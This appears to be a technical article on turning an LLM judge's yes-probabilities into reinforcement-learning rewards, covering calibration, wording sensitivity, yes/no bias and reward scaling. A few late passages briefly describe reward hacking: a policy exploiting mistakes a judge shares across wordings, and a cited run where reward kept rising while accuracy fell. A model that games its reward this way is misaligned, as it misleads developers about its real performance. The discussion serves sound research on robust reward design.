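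Suppose the judge scores 60 outputs at 0.95, of which 48 are good, and 40 at 0.30, of which 14 are good. The shares are 0.80 and 0.35, so the gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, and

$$\text{ECE}=0.6\times0.15+0.4\times0.05=0.11$$

The judge overrates the high-scoring outputs and underrates the low-scoring ones. Expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't show the direction of these errors, which is a reason to look at the calibration curve as well.

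Small samples inflate ECE. If a bin holds 20 outputs and the true share of good ones is 0.8, chance alone will move the observed share about 0.07 away from 0.8 on average. A perfectly calibrated judge would therefore appear to have an error of several percentage points. The result also depends on where the bin edges fall, so a report should give the number of bins and the number of outputs.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the score $s_i$ and the label $y_i$, which is 1 for a good output and 0 for a bad one:

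$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i-y_i)^2$$

In the example, the Brier score is about 0.20. Replacing every score with 0.62, the overall share of good outputs, lowers ECE to zero, even though the scores no longer distinguish good outputs from bad ones. The Brier score rises to 0.24, correctly ranking the constant score as worse. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out this weakness of ECE. The Brier score avoids it because it is a proper scoring rule, which Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) define in *ConfTuner* as a loss whose expected value is lowest when the prediction equals the true probability.

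The Brier score also splits into three parts, known as the Murphy decomposition. With one score per bin,

$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{0.0145}_{\text{reliability error}}-\underbrace{0.0486}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{0.2356}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

for the example. Reliability error is the weighted average of the squared gaps. Resolution measures how far the bins' shares of good outputs lie from the overall share, and uncertainty depends only on that overall share. Two sets of scores can have the same ECE and very different resolution. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example with three confidence signals whose ECEs were between 0.036 and 0.043. A signal based on behavioral consensus had more than twice the resolution of verbal confidence, though the signals covered different sets of questions.

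### Token probabilities and written probabilities

To get a verbalized probability instead of a token-level one, people typically ask the judge for an integer from 0 to 100 and explain what 0 and 100 mean. The code that reads the judge's answer also needs a rule for answers without a number.

Written probabilities cluster on a few round values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, had six models answer questions and state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. For each model, the three most common values made up 78.2% to 92.1% of responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 in 68.4% of cases and was right in 79% of those. For every model, a scale from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better than the scale from 0 to 100. Clustering weakens a reward because outputs with the same number get no advantage over one another.

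Token probabilities often have the opposite problem and pile up near 0 and 1. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compares token probabilities with written ones on 490 pairs of responses, where the judge had to say which response was better. When the token probability of "A" was above 0.8, it averaged 0.98, but response A was better only 61% of the time. Written probabilities above 0.8 averaged 0.88, and A was better 76% of the time. The average gap across five bins was 0.27 for token probabilities and 0.12 for written ones. Unlike ECE, this average gives every bin equal weight, regardless of how many pairs it contains.

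Earlier work also reached conflicting conclusions. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that P(True) was much better calibrated for large models when the prompt included worked examples. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that chat models' written confidence was often better calibrated than their token probabilities. Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that written confidence fell mostly between 80% and 100%, usually on a multiple of five, as Jhang (2026) recounts in *Hearsay or Fact?*.

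Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, offer an explanation for the disagreement. They took answers that five open models had written to questions from four datasets, giving 20 model-dataset pairs. They kept each answer, its written confidence and its correctness label fixed, and changed only the text that came before the answer when they measured its token probability. In one condition, this text was the question alone. In another, it was the prompt that had produced the answer, which also asked the model to state its confidence.

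With the bare question, the expected calibration errors (ECEs) of the written and token scores differed by 0.304 on average. Switching to the original prompt changed that difference by 0.287, and in eight of the 20 settings it changed which score was better calibrated. The mean token score rose from 0.149, too low in most settings, to 0.732, too high in all of them. The token score also ranked the answers better, with its area under the ROC curve (AUROC) rising from 0.568 to 0.757, while the written score's stayed at 0.702. Two studies of the same models can therefore disagree about which score is better because they read the token probabilities after different prompts.

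Most of this shift came from the instruction rather than the position of the answer. Their token score is the average probability of the answer's own tokens, so these effect sizes don't carry over directly to a yes-probability. But a calibration check still has to use the exact prompt and chat template that will supply the reward, and it should also use outputs from the policy. When Kim and Kang gave a model an answer to rate, its written confidence was only 0.056 higher for the correct reference answer than for a plausible wrong answer from another model.

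Two other studies compared both kinds of score on the same questions. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B trivia questions and read P(True), which closely resembles a yes-probability. P(True) had an ECE of 0.22, against 0.50 for written confidence. It also ranked answers far better, with an AUROC near 0.85 compared with 0.564. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested seven open models on multiple-choice questions in English and 16 African languages. In the African languages, token probabilities had an ECE of 0.429 and written confidence had 0.561, while in English the two were about equal. In both studies, the models assessed their own answers.

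The evidence on judges is less favorable to token probabilities. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, had several generations of GPT models score summaries that experts had also rated. The token-based method, G-Eval, averages the possible ratings, weighted by the judge's token probabilities. G-Eval's agreement with the experts was more robust across criteria of differing subjectivity with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but written confidence was more robust with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. This test measured rank agreement, not calibration, and the written scores came from prompts that also made the judge argue both sides. In a separate test on factual accuracy, adding only a warning that the judge had been overconfident in the past lowered the ECE of written confidence by 4.5 percentage points for older models and 3.6 for newer ones.

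The choice may depend on whether the judge's interface returns token probabilities. Hsiao's survey of commercial interfaces through March 2026 found that Claude models had never returned them and that Gemini models stopped returning them with 3.0 Pro. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned them only in some configurations and for at most five tokens, down from 20 for earlier models. With an open judge, the token score is the better starting point for a reward because it rarely produces ties, but its calibration still needs checking.

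### Calibration figures for judges that reason first

In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) measured calibration in judges that write out their reasoning and then choose the better of two responses. They compared three ways of estimating how likely a verdict is to be right: the confidence the judge wrote, the share of ten sampled verdicts that agreed, and a linear probe on the judge's activations, like the classifiers in the previous section. They trained the probe on labeled verdicts to minimize the Brier score.

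These are the ECEs for a prompted 70-billion-parameter Llama judge:

| Test set | Written confidence | Agreement of ten verdicts | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 0.131 | 0.208 | 0.025 |
| PPE Preference | 0.121 | 0.226 | 0.047 |
| JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.243 | 0.077 |
| RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.052 | 0.067 |

The probe's training data came from the two PPE collections, which cover human preferences and answers with a known correct solution. It wasn't trained on JudgeBench or RewardBench. Averaging over several reasoning traces, the previous section's remedy for scores that collapse to 0 or 1, works much like measuring how often sampled verdicts agree. For this judge, that agreement was badly overconfident on three of the four sets. But for a Qwen judge with 32 billion parameters, agreement was better calibrated than written confidence on PPE Preference, with an ECE of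 0.083 compared with 0.194. So averaging traces makes scores more finely graded but doesn't ensure that they are calibrated.

The order reverses on RewardBench because its examples are easier. The judges are right more often there, so the high confidence they habitually write happens to match their accuracy, while the probe's estimates are too low. A low ECE on an easy test set is therefore weak evidence of calibration on harder outputs. These experiments did not include token probabilities. They also measured confidence in the verdict, so the output of a similar probe on a yes-or-no judge would need to be converted before use as a reward. If the judge answers "No" and the probe gives 0.9, the score for the output is 0.1.

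### What recalibration does to a reward

Recalibration uses labeled outputs to fit a function that maps the judge's scores to better probabilities. Let $\ell$ be the log-odds, so the two-way probability is $\sigma(\ell)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Three methods are common.

- Temperature scaling replaces $\sigma(\ell)$ with $\sigma(\ell/T)$. A temperature above 1 pulls every score toward 0.5.
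- Platt scaling uses $\sigma(a\ell+b)$ with $a>0$. The extra term $b$ can correct a judge that is too generous or too strict overall.
- Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. As Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) explain in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, it pools neighboring scores. For instance, if the share of good outputs is 0.7 in one block of scores and 0.6 in an equally large block just above it, both blocks get 0.65.

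In the ECE example, the scores 0.95 and 0.30 should have been 0.80 and 0.35. Platt scaling with $a\approx0.53$ and $b\approx-0.17$ corrects both exactly. Temperature scaling can't correct both because it has no second parameter to offset the judge's overall bias toward "yes". A temperature of about 2.1 lowers 0.95 to 0.80 but raises 0.30 to 0.40 instead of 0.35.

What this does to training depends on the scale of the reward. If the reward is the log-odds, Platt scaling changes each reward in a group from $\ell_i$ to $a\ell_i+b$. The group mean $\bar\ell$ becomes $a\bar\ell+b$ and the standard deviation $s$ becomes $as$, so the advantage is

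$$A_i'=\frac{(a\ell_i+b)-(a\bar\ell+b)}{a\,s}=\frac{\ell_i-\bar\ell}{s}=A_i$$

Neither $a$ nor $b$ has any effect, so temperature scaling, which is the special case $a=1/T$ and $b=0$, has none either. If the training code subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, $b$ still cancels, but $a$ scales every update.

If the reward is the probability, recalibration changes the spacing between outputs. Take three outputs with two-way probabilities of 0.50, 0.90 and 0.99. A temperature of 2 changes them to 0.50, 0.75 and 0.91. Group normalization then gives these advantages:

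| Reward | Output at 0.50 | Output at 0.90 | Output at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probability | −1.39 | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| Probability after $T=2$ | −1.31 | 0.18 | 1.12 |
| Log-odds, before or after Platt scaling | −1.21 | −0.04 | 1.24 |

The ranking is the same in every row, but the effect of training on the middle output changes. With the original probabilities, training reinforces it about half as strongly as the best output. After recalibration, training reinforces it only about a sixth as strongly, and with log-odds, training slightly discourages it.

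Isotonic regression fits a step function, so it can remove differences between scores. Outputs on the same step receive the same reward, and if a whole group falls on one step, every advantage in that group is zero. Two nearly identical scores on either side of a boundary between steps can also receive very different rewards. A smooth method such as Platt scaling is safer for a group-normalized reward.

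A strictly increasing recalibration keeps scores in the same order, so it cannot make the judge better at picking the best output. Landesberg proves this for choosing the highest-scoring response to a prompt, and Grimbly found the same limit when using Platt scaling on each African language. The scaling lowered ECE but did not change the share of questions that a model could answer while keeping its error rate within its English error rate, because that share depends on the order of the scores.

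Recalibration is still worthwhile when the score's exact value matters, such as when the training code applies a cutoff or adds the score to a reward from an answer key. The labels should come from the task at hand. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, fitted recalibration functions for judges' written probabilities on one of eight kinds of task and applied them to another. The harm rate was 0.34 for Platt scaling with labels from the original task and 0.09 for temperature scaling with only 16 labels from the new task. These results differ in both method and labels, but they suggest that a few relevant labels can be more useful than many from other tasks. The policy's outputs also drift during training, so a fit made at the start can become outdated.

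Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can guarantee calibration on a new task from unlabeled scores alone without an assumption that restricts how scores relate to correctness on that task. Zollo and colleagues recalibrate without labels by checking whether two sampled answers to a question agree. This calibrates the score to how consistently a model answers, which matches correctness only to the extent that consistent answers tend to be right.

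### Why a calibrated judge can still be useless

A judge might recognize how hard a question is but be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one. Such a judge could give every answer to a question the same score, equal to the share of the policy's answers to that question that are good. If the policy answers one question correctly nine times in ten and another once in ten, the judge would score every answer to the first at 0.9 and every answer to the second at 0.1.

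This judge is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. Its high resolution, which comes entirely from differences between questions, gives it a Brier score of 0.09, far better than the 0.25 from scoring every answer at 0.5. Its AUROC over all 20 answers is 0.9. But all the rewards within each group are tied, so the policy learns nothing. A little noise in the scores would make this worse, because group normalization would amplify the noise.

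Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, use nearly the same example to introduce a measure that exposes the problem. For each question $x$ that has both correct and incorrect answers, they compute

$$\text{AUROC}_x=P(s^+>s^-)+\tfrac12 P(s^+=s^-)$$

where $s^+$ is the score of a random correct answer to that question and $s^-$ the score of a random incorrect one. They then average over questions. The judge in the example gets 0.5, which is no better than chance.

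Zhou and colleagues found the same weakness in real scores. They tested four measures of a model's certainty in its own reasoning, using five models on mathematics and science questions. For every model and measure, certainty distinguished easy questions from hard ones better than it distinguished correct from incorrect answers to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, all four measures were close to chance at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers to the same question. These scores came from the token probabilities of the reasoning itself, so they don't show how often a separate judge has this weakness.

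In Landesberg's main experiment, GPT-5 was the judge and wrote a score from 0 to 100 for each of four responses to each of 5,000 user prompts. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores across all responses, but only 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's mean. Choosing the highest-scoring response gained 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have given over a random choice. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores, and group normalization discards that part. Ties also made selection worse, since about two-thirds of response pairs for the same prompt had equal scores. Landesberg tested selection among finished responses, not training, but GRPO relies on the same comparisons within a prompt.

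A poorly calibrated judge can still train a policy well if it ranks answers to the same prompt correctly. Suppose a judge scores every good answer at 0.02 and every bad one at 0.01. These scores are far too low for the good answers, but every group with both kinds of answer gets correctly signed advantages. If the reward is purely group-normalized, within-prompt AUROC is therefore more important than ECE, which shows whether the score can also be read as a probability. A report on a judge should give both, along with the share of tied pairs. The pairwise test by Shen and colleagues in the first section is a stricter version of the within-prompt measure because ties count as failures.

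Measuring expected calibration error (ECE) requires only one labeled output per prompt, but testing within-prompt ranking requires several, including at least one good and one bad. If the policy succeeds on a prompt 10% of the time, eight sampled outputs will include both kinds about 57% of the time. Labeling eight outputs for each of 200 such prompts would therefore give 1,600 labels for ECE but only about 114 prompts for the ranking test.

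## Testing how far the wording moves the score

A yes-probability depends on the wording of the judge instruction as well as on the output. If an equally reasonable rewording ranks the same outputs differently, part of the training signal comes from the wording. Measuring this before training takes little compute, since each output needs only one forward pass per wording.

### What can change without changing the question

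| What changes | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Is the response correct? | Is the response accurate? |
| Chat template | Plain text ending in "Answer:" | The same text inside the markers that chat models expect around each turn |
| Answer words | Yes or No | True or False |
| Polarity | Is it correct? | Is it wrong? |
| Order of the parts | Instruction after the solution, "Yes or No" | Instruction before the solution, "No or Yes" |
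| Examples | None | Two sample judgments |

A reasonable test takes 100 prompts, samples eight outputs for each from the policy, and scores every output under six wordings, for a total of 4,800 forward passes. The code records the log-odds and reverses their sign wherever "Yes" means the output is bad. Three numbers then describe the effect of the wording:

- The spread is the standard deviation of an output's log-odds across wordings, averaged over outputs.
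- The within-prompt rank correlation compares how two wordings order the eight outputs to the same prompt, averaged over prompts and pairs of wordings.
- The flip share is the proportion of outputs that fall on opposite sides of the cutoff under two wordings.

The test also needs a baseline, because a judge can change its answer even when the wording stays the same. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) ran each of two wordings twice and subtracted the judge's agreement between repeats of the same wording from its agreement across wordings. Repeats matter most for judges that write out their reasoning. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 prompts. Rerunning the same setup at temperature zero changed the outcome on 21.2% of the prompts, but moved the overall score by only about one point.

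The sign reversal also needs checking. The first version of *JudgeSense* included a template with inverted polarity, which inflated the measured disagreement for every judge.

### Shifts that cancel and shifts that do not

For one prompt, let $\ell_{iw}$ be the log-odds of output $i$ under wording $w$. It splits into three parts:

$$\ell_{iw}=a_i+b_w+c_{iw}$$

Here $a_i$ is the output's average score across wordings, $b_w$ is the amount wording $w$ shifts the score of every output for this prompt, and $c_{iw}$ is the remaining effect, which depends on the combination of wording and output. When the reward is the log-odds, group normalization removes $b_w$, just as it removes the constant term in Platt scaling, but not $c_{iw}$.

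The table shows four wordings applied to the same three outputs.

| Log-odds | Advantages if the reward is the log-odds | Advantages if the reward is the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | −1.34, 0.28, 1.06 |
| 3, 4, 5 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | −1.36, 0.35, 1.01 |
| −3, −2, −1 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | −1.06, −0.28, 1.34 |
| 1, 3, 2 | −1.22, 1.22, 0 | −1.34, 1.06, 0.28 |

The second wording adds 2 to every log-odds and the third subtracts 4, but neither changes the advantages computed from log-odds. Advantages computed from probabilities do change, because the logistic function compresses differences near 0 and 1. The second wording changes them slightly, while the third makes training discourage the middle output instead of reinforcing it. If the code subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, the second wording also makes the updates about five times smaller,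 because the gap between the best and worst outputs falls from 0.22 to 0.04.

The fourth wording swaps the ranks of the second and third outputs, so training reinforces a different output most strongly on either scale. The flip share does not reflect this change, because all the log-odds in the first and fourth rows are positive and no verdict changes. The rank correlation between the two rows, however, is only 0.5. The third wording flips every verdict but does not change the ranking. For a group-normalized reward, the rank correlation is therefore the most important of the three numbers. The flip share matters when the training code applies a cutoff.

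The code needs to score all outputs in a group with the same wording. If it scored the first output with the second wording and the other two with the first wording, the log-odds would be 3, 2 and 3, and the worst output would tie with the best.

### How often verdicts change

Most published tests count changes in generated verdicts, so they don't separate a shift common to all outputs from changes that reorder them. The factuality task in *JudgeSense* comes closest to a yes-or-no reward. Judges said whether each of 250 statements was true, under two instructions such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" Across the 24 judges that were consistent enough to measure, rewording lowered agreement by an average of 5.7 percentage points beyond the judges' own inconsistency, with losses ranging from 1.2 to 14.0 points. The average loss was 18.1 points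 when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, a scale with more boundaries that rewording can push a verdict across. It fell to 7.4 points when Bellibatlu and colleagues collapsed the ratings into high and low.

Two other tasks in the benchmark are more informative about group-normalized training because the judge picked the better of two texts for the same question. Becoming more lenient overall could not change its choice. Rewording lowered agreement by 4.5 points when the texts were chatbot responses and 3.4 points when they were search passages. These pairs had a clear human preference or a large difference in relevance. Outputs from one policy are usually closer in quality, so rewording might reorder them more often.

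Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, report a much larger effect. Five judges answered yes-or-no questions about dialogue, such as whether a response was understandable, under five wordings. Agreement between wordings, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the level expected by chance), averaged between 0.26 and 0.39 for each of the four questions. Repeating the same prompts gave 0.89, and human annotators who received the reworded instructions reached 0.80. Kappa can be low even when most verdicts match, because the agreement expected by chance is high when one answer is much more common. On the yes-or-no tasks, the original wording matched the majority verdict in 94.7% of cases.

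Other studies also find that the effect varies by judge. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested three wordings and measured macro-F1, an accuracy score that weights all classes equally. For a single judge and language, the best and worst wordings differed by 5.5 to 9.6 points on average, but the mean scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 moved by less than one point. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), switching between two equivalent templates reversed the majority preference in 5 of 20 cases, a sample too small to estimate a rate. Changing the content of the instruction can have a larger effect. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, one setup removed the request for reasoning and several other instructions, and the share of prompts with changed outcomes was 28.2 percentage points higher than in reruns with the original instructions.

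A low sampling temperature can make wording effects look larger in verdicts than they are in the log-odds. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.6-27B judge 40 pairs of responses under 48 wordings. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 almost eliminated the variation between repeated calls, but the variation due to wording rose 4.79-fold. Two wordings that give log-odds of 0.5 and −0.5 illustrate their explanation. At temperature 1, the judge answers "Yes" 62% of the time under the first wording and 38% under the second. At temperature 0, it always answers "Yes" under the first and "No" under the second. For competition problems, Shen and colleagues divided the log-odds by a temperature below 1 before converting them to a reward, which similarly widens such gaps near a probability of 0.5.

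### TOPReward's template and answer word

TOPReward tests token probabilities themselves in its appendices. Chen and colleagues wrapped the robot-video prompt in a chat template and again measured the rank correlation with the true frame order.

| Robot data | Qwen3-VL-8B, plain | Qwen3-VL-8B, chat | Molmo2-8B, plain | Molmo2-8B, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed YAM | 0.947 | 0.269 | 0.570 | 0.408 |
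| Franka | 0.943 | 0.528 | 0.696 | 0.615 |
| Single-armed YAM | 0.946 | 0.703 | 0.691 | 0.546 |
| Mean | 0.945 | 0.500 | 0.652 | 0.523 |

A rank correlation doesn't change when every score in a video moves by the same amount, so the template must have changed the order of the scores within videos, which group normalization can't remove. But the prompt was written as a sentence for the model to complete, ending in "The answer is:", and a judge instruction written for chat may do better with the template.

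The evidence for the choice of answer word is weaker. The researchers compared the mean probabilities of tokens at the end of successful and failed videos and chose "True" because it had the largest absolute difference. They show the ten largest differences but report no rank correlations for other answer words. The comparison also favors "True" because the prompt asks whether the statement "is True or not", which makes the model more likely to output that word. A fairer test would rewrite the prompt for each pair of answer words and compare how well the resulting scores rank outputs.

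The researchers also tried scoring the probability of the whole task instruction given the video, which worked less well. They suspect that the model gives a high probability to the name of any object visible in the video. If the video shows an apple, for example, the word "apple" becomes likely whether or not the robot has peeled it.

### A pull towards "Yes" or "No"

Some models favor one answer word regardless of the question. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) read the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No" from 12 open models on question sets where half the correct answers were "Yes". The models leaned moderately towards "No". In the most extreme case they list, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B gave the same answer to about 91% of reading-comprehension questions and got 59.0% right. The instruction-tuned version got 86.6% right. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also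 found a preference for "No" in sentiment judgments, but *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that the direction of the preference depended on the model.

Braun (2025) concludes in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* that models lean towards answering "No" in English, whether "No" means agreement or disagreement. Five models classified 3,394 legal texts, first by choosing between two named options and then by answering yes-or-no versions of the same question. GPT-4o chose the second option 1,265 times but answered "No" 2,145 times when asked whether the first option was right. However, the named options came in a fixed order, so a preference for the first one listed could produce the same change.

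Braun's opposed questions check this more directly. A model with no bias towards either word would output "Yes" for exactly one of "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?" on each text, or 3,394 times in total. The totals were 4,283 for Llama-3.1-8B, 4,076 for Mistral, 4,346 for Gemma, 4,414 for Llama-3.3-70B and 3,335 for GPT-4o. Four of the five models output "Yes" too often, which could come from a bias towards "Yes" or from errors in interpreting "disagree".

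*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separates several of these causes by varying the question's polarity, the printed order of the answers and their labels. The study sampled answers from ten models on 20 moral dilemmas. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of −0.70 towards the word "No" and a further bias of −0.21 towards the answer printed last. GPT-5.6-Luna had almost no bias towards either word, at −0.03, but it favored the affirmative answer by 0.42 when neutral labels such as A and B replaced the words. A judge can therefore pass a simple flipped-question test and still show a preference with other labels.

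How much this bias matters for training depends on whether it is the same for every output. Huang found that it was largest on dilemmas where the model was uncertain and small where the model strongly favored one answer. A constant shift in log-odds produces this pattern, because it changes a probability near 0.5 much more than one near 0 or 1. Such a shift would cancel in a group-normalized log-odds reward. But this pattern was found across different dilemmas, not across different answers to one question, so a builder still has to check whether the shift cancels on the policy's own outputs.

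### Subtracting the score of an empty input

One remedy is contextual calibration, which runs the judge on an input with no content, such as "N/A" in place of the solution. Subtracting the judge's log-odds for that input from every score removes the preference the prompt creates by itself. This takes one extra forward pass per wording, or one per question if the "N/A" input still includes the question.

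Bhatt and Ivanova compared this correction with two others. Batch calibration subtracts the average log-probability of each answer word over a batch of real inputs, without using labels. Their own method estimates those averages from 100 labeled examples, half of them "Yes". These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, including the extreme case above:

| Questions and model | No correction | Empty input | Batch average | Balanced examples |
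|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension, base | 59.0% | 70.8% | 85.5% | 87.9% |
| Reading comprehension, instruction-tuned | 86.6% | 89.4% | 88.7% | 88.7% |
| Properties of objects, instruction-tuned | 86.3% | 86.2% | 86.3% | 86.3% |

All three corrections shift every log-odds by a constant, so the gains come from moving scores across the cutoff. Such a shift has no effect on a group-normalized log-odds reward, but it can help when the reward is a probability or has a cutoff. The batch-average correction also assumes that about half the inputs deserve a "Yes", and the actual share can move far from half as the policy trains.

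A correction also has to be refitted for each prompt. The transfer tests used three prompt formats: no instruction, an instruction alone, and an instruction with two examples. A correction fitted to one format kept at least 80% of its benefit under another in only 65 of 624 cases. All these tests used fixed questions, and none involved training a policy on the corrected scores.

### Averaging opposite polarities

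Asking both "Is it correct?" and "Is it wrong?" doubles the number of forward passes. Suppose the judge's assessment contributes $s$ to the log-odds of "Yes" for the first question and $-s$ for the second, while a pull towards "Yes" adds $w$ to both. Then

$$\frac{\ell_{\text{correct}}-\ell_{\text{wrong}}}{2}=\frac{(s+w)-(-s+w)}{2}=s$$

This removes the pull even if it differs between outputs, which subtracting a constant can't do. Reversing the printed order of "Yes" and "No" as well removes a preference for position but brings the total to four passes.

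The method depends on the judge understanding the negated question. If the judge ignores the negation, both log-odds equal $s+w$ and their difference is zero, so the assessment disappears along with the pull. Group normalization would then amplify any remaining noise. This is a real risk with small judges. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) added "Is it false that" to yes-or-no questions and read the label log-probabilities of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model contradicted its original answer on 79.7% of the questions, and the Jev-style models did worse.

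Reversing the meaning of the answer words causes similar trouble. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026), models had to answer "No" when something was correct. Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts scored 0.479 against the true labels, where guessing would score 0.5, while Qwen2.5-14B's scored 0.802. Before averaging the scores from a question and its negation, a builder should check that the negated question's score, with its sign reversed, ranks outputs much as the original score does. None of these studies trained a policy on the averaged score.

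### Averaging over wordings

Averaging the log-odds over several paraphrases is the only one of the three remedies that directly targets $c_{iw}$. If those errors are independent across wordings, averaging $K$ wordings divides their variance by $K$, so using four wordings halves the standard deviation but takes four times the compute. For the wordings (1, 2, 3), (3, 4, 5) and (1, 3, 2) from the earlier table, the average is (1.67, 3, 3.33), which ranks the third output first again.

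Subasic and colleagues measured the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores on three fixed datasets. It was 0.42, 0.47 and 0.49 with the original wording, and 0.54, 0.55 and 0.54 with the average of five wordings. Keeping only the cases where more than half the wordings agreed gave 0.63, 0.62 and 0.55, but this discards the hard cases, and a training run needs a reward for every output. They also trained a classifier to predict when one wording is enough, which cut the average number of calls from five to about two. They did not compare averaging across wordings with making the same number of calls using a single wording, so the different wordings may not account for the whole gain.

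Averaging can't correct a mistake that the judge makes under every wording. Such mistakes are part of $a_i$, and a policy can exploit them. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result for averages of several reward functions. If their errors average to zero, the gap between the policy's expected gold reward and the best achievable value shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ rewards. If they share a bias, the policy converges on what the biased average favors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites experiments in which even reward models with different pretraining shared some failures.

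The closest test during training averaged over models instead of wordings. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward was the mean log-probability of "Yes" from three frozen models and the policy itself. This reward was smoother than one from a single evaluator, and accuracy on GSM8K rose at first. With longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Different wordings given to one frozen judge probably share more failures than four different models do, so averaging over wordings is better suited to reducing noise than to preventing reward hacking.

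## Scaling the score for reinforcement learning

Because GRPO divides by the spread of scores within a group, four nearly equal scores can produce updates just as large as four very different ones. The scale of the reward, such as probability or log-odds, determines how much each output in the group counts.

### Narrow and wide groups

Suppose four outputs to one prompt have yes-probabilities of 0.990, 0.992, 0.994 and 0.996, and four outputs to another prompt have 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The standard deviations are 0.0026 and 0.26, a hundredfold difference, but dividing by them removes it:

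| Reward | Advantages in the narrow group | Advantages in the wide group |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | −1.16, −0.39, 0.39, 1.16 | −1.16, −0.39, 0.39, 1.16 |
| Log-probability | −1.16, −0.39, 0.39, 1.16 | −1.32, −0.17, 0.51, 0.98 |
| Log-odds | −1.04, −0.48, 0.25, 1.27 | −1.18, −0.34, 0.34, 1.18 |

These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by $n-1$. Earlier examples divided by $n$, which makes advantages in a group of four about 15% larger. Training libraries differ in which divisor they use.

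Whether the narrow group's differences mean anything depends on the judge's noise. If a change of wording typically moves one output's log-odds by 0.2 relative to the others, a probability near 0.993 changes by about 0.0014, which is more than half the narrow group's standard deviation. In the wide group, the same 0.2 shift is less than a fifth of the standard deviation. Using log-odds as the reward doesn't fix this, because it stretches the noise along with the differences. Rounding can add to the problem. In bfloat16, numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so a "Yes" logit near 21 can only change in steps of 0.125.

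Judge scores that barely differ within a group have little effect when the code adds them to a reward that varies more. If an answer key gives two outputs 1 and two outputs 0, the group's standard deviation is about 0.58, and a gap of 0.002 in yes-probability changes an advantage by less than 0.004. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) combines a judge score with a reward for successful execution and proves that the judge adds nothing to the ranking if it gives every output in the group the same score. When the judge's score is the only reward, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives its noise full weight.

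### Where each reward is flat or steep

The same change in the judge's log-odds changes the reward by different amounts on the three scales. If $p$ is the two-way probability, the slope with respect to the log-odds is $p(1-p)$ for the probability, $1-p$ for the log-probability and 1 for the log-odds.

| Two-way probability | Slope of probability | Slope of log-probability | Slope of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
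| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

If the reward is the probability itself, it changes little when an output improves near 0 or 1. Raising a hopeless output from 0.001 to 0.01 adds only 0.009, while raising a doubtful one from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.1. The log-probability changes little only near 1, and it rises as much from 0.001 to 0.01 as from 0.1 to 1. The log-odds remain sensitive at both ends, and going from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3, slightly more than going from 0.5 to 0.9.

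These slopes matter most when one output's score is far from the rest. Take seven outputs with probabilities of 0.60, 0.65 and so on up to 0.90, and add an eighth at either 0.0001 or 0.9999:

| Reward | Advantage of the output at 0.0001 | Gap it leaves between 0.60 and 0.90 | Advantage of the output at 0.9999 | Advantage it leaves to 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | −2.32 | 1.06 | 1.64 | 0.89 |
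| Log-probability | −2.47 | 0.13 | 1.52 | 0.90 |
| Log-odds | −2.44 | 0.48 | 2.42 | 0.00 |

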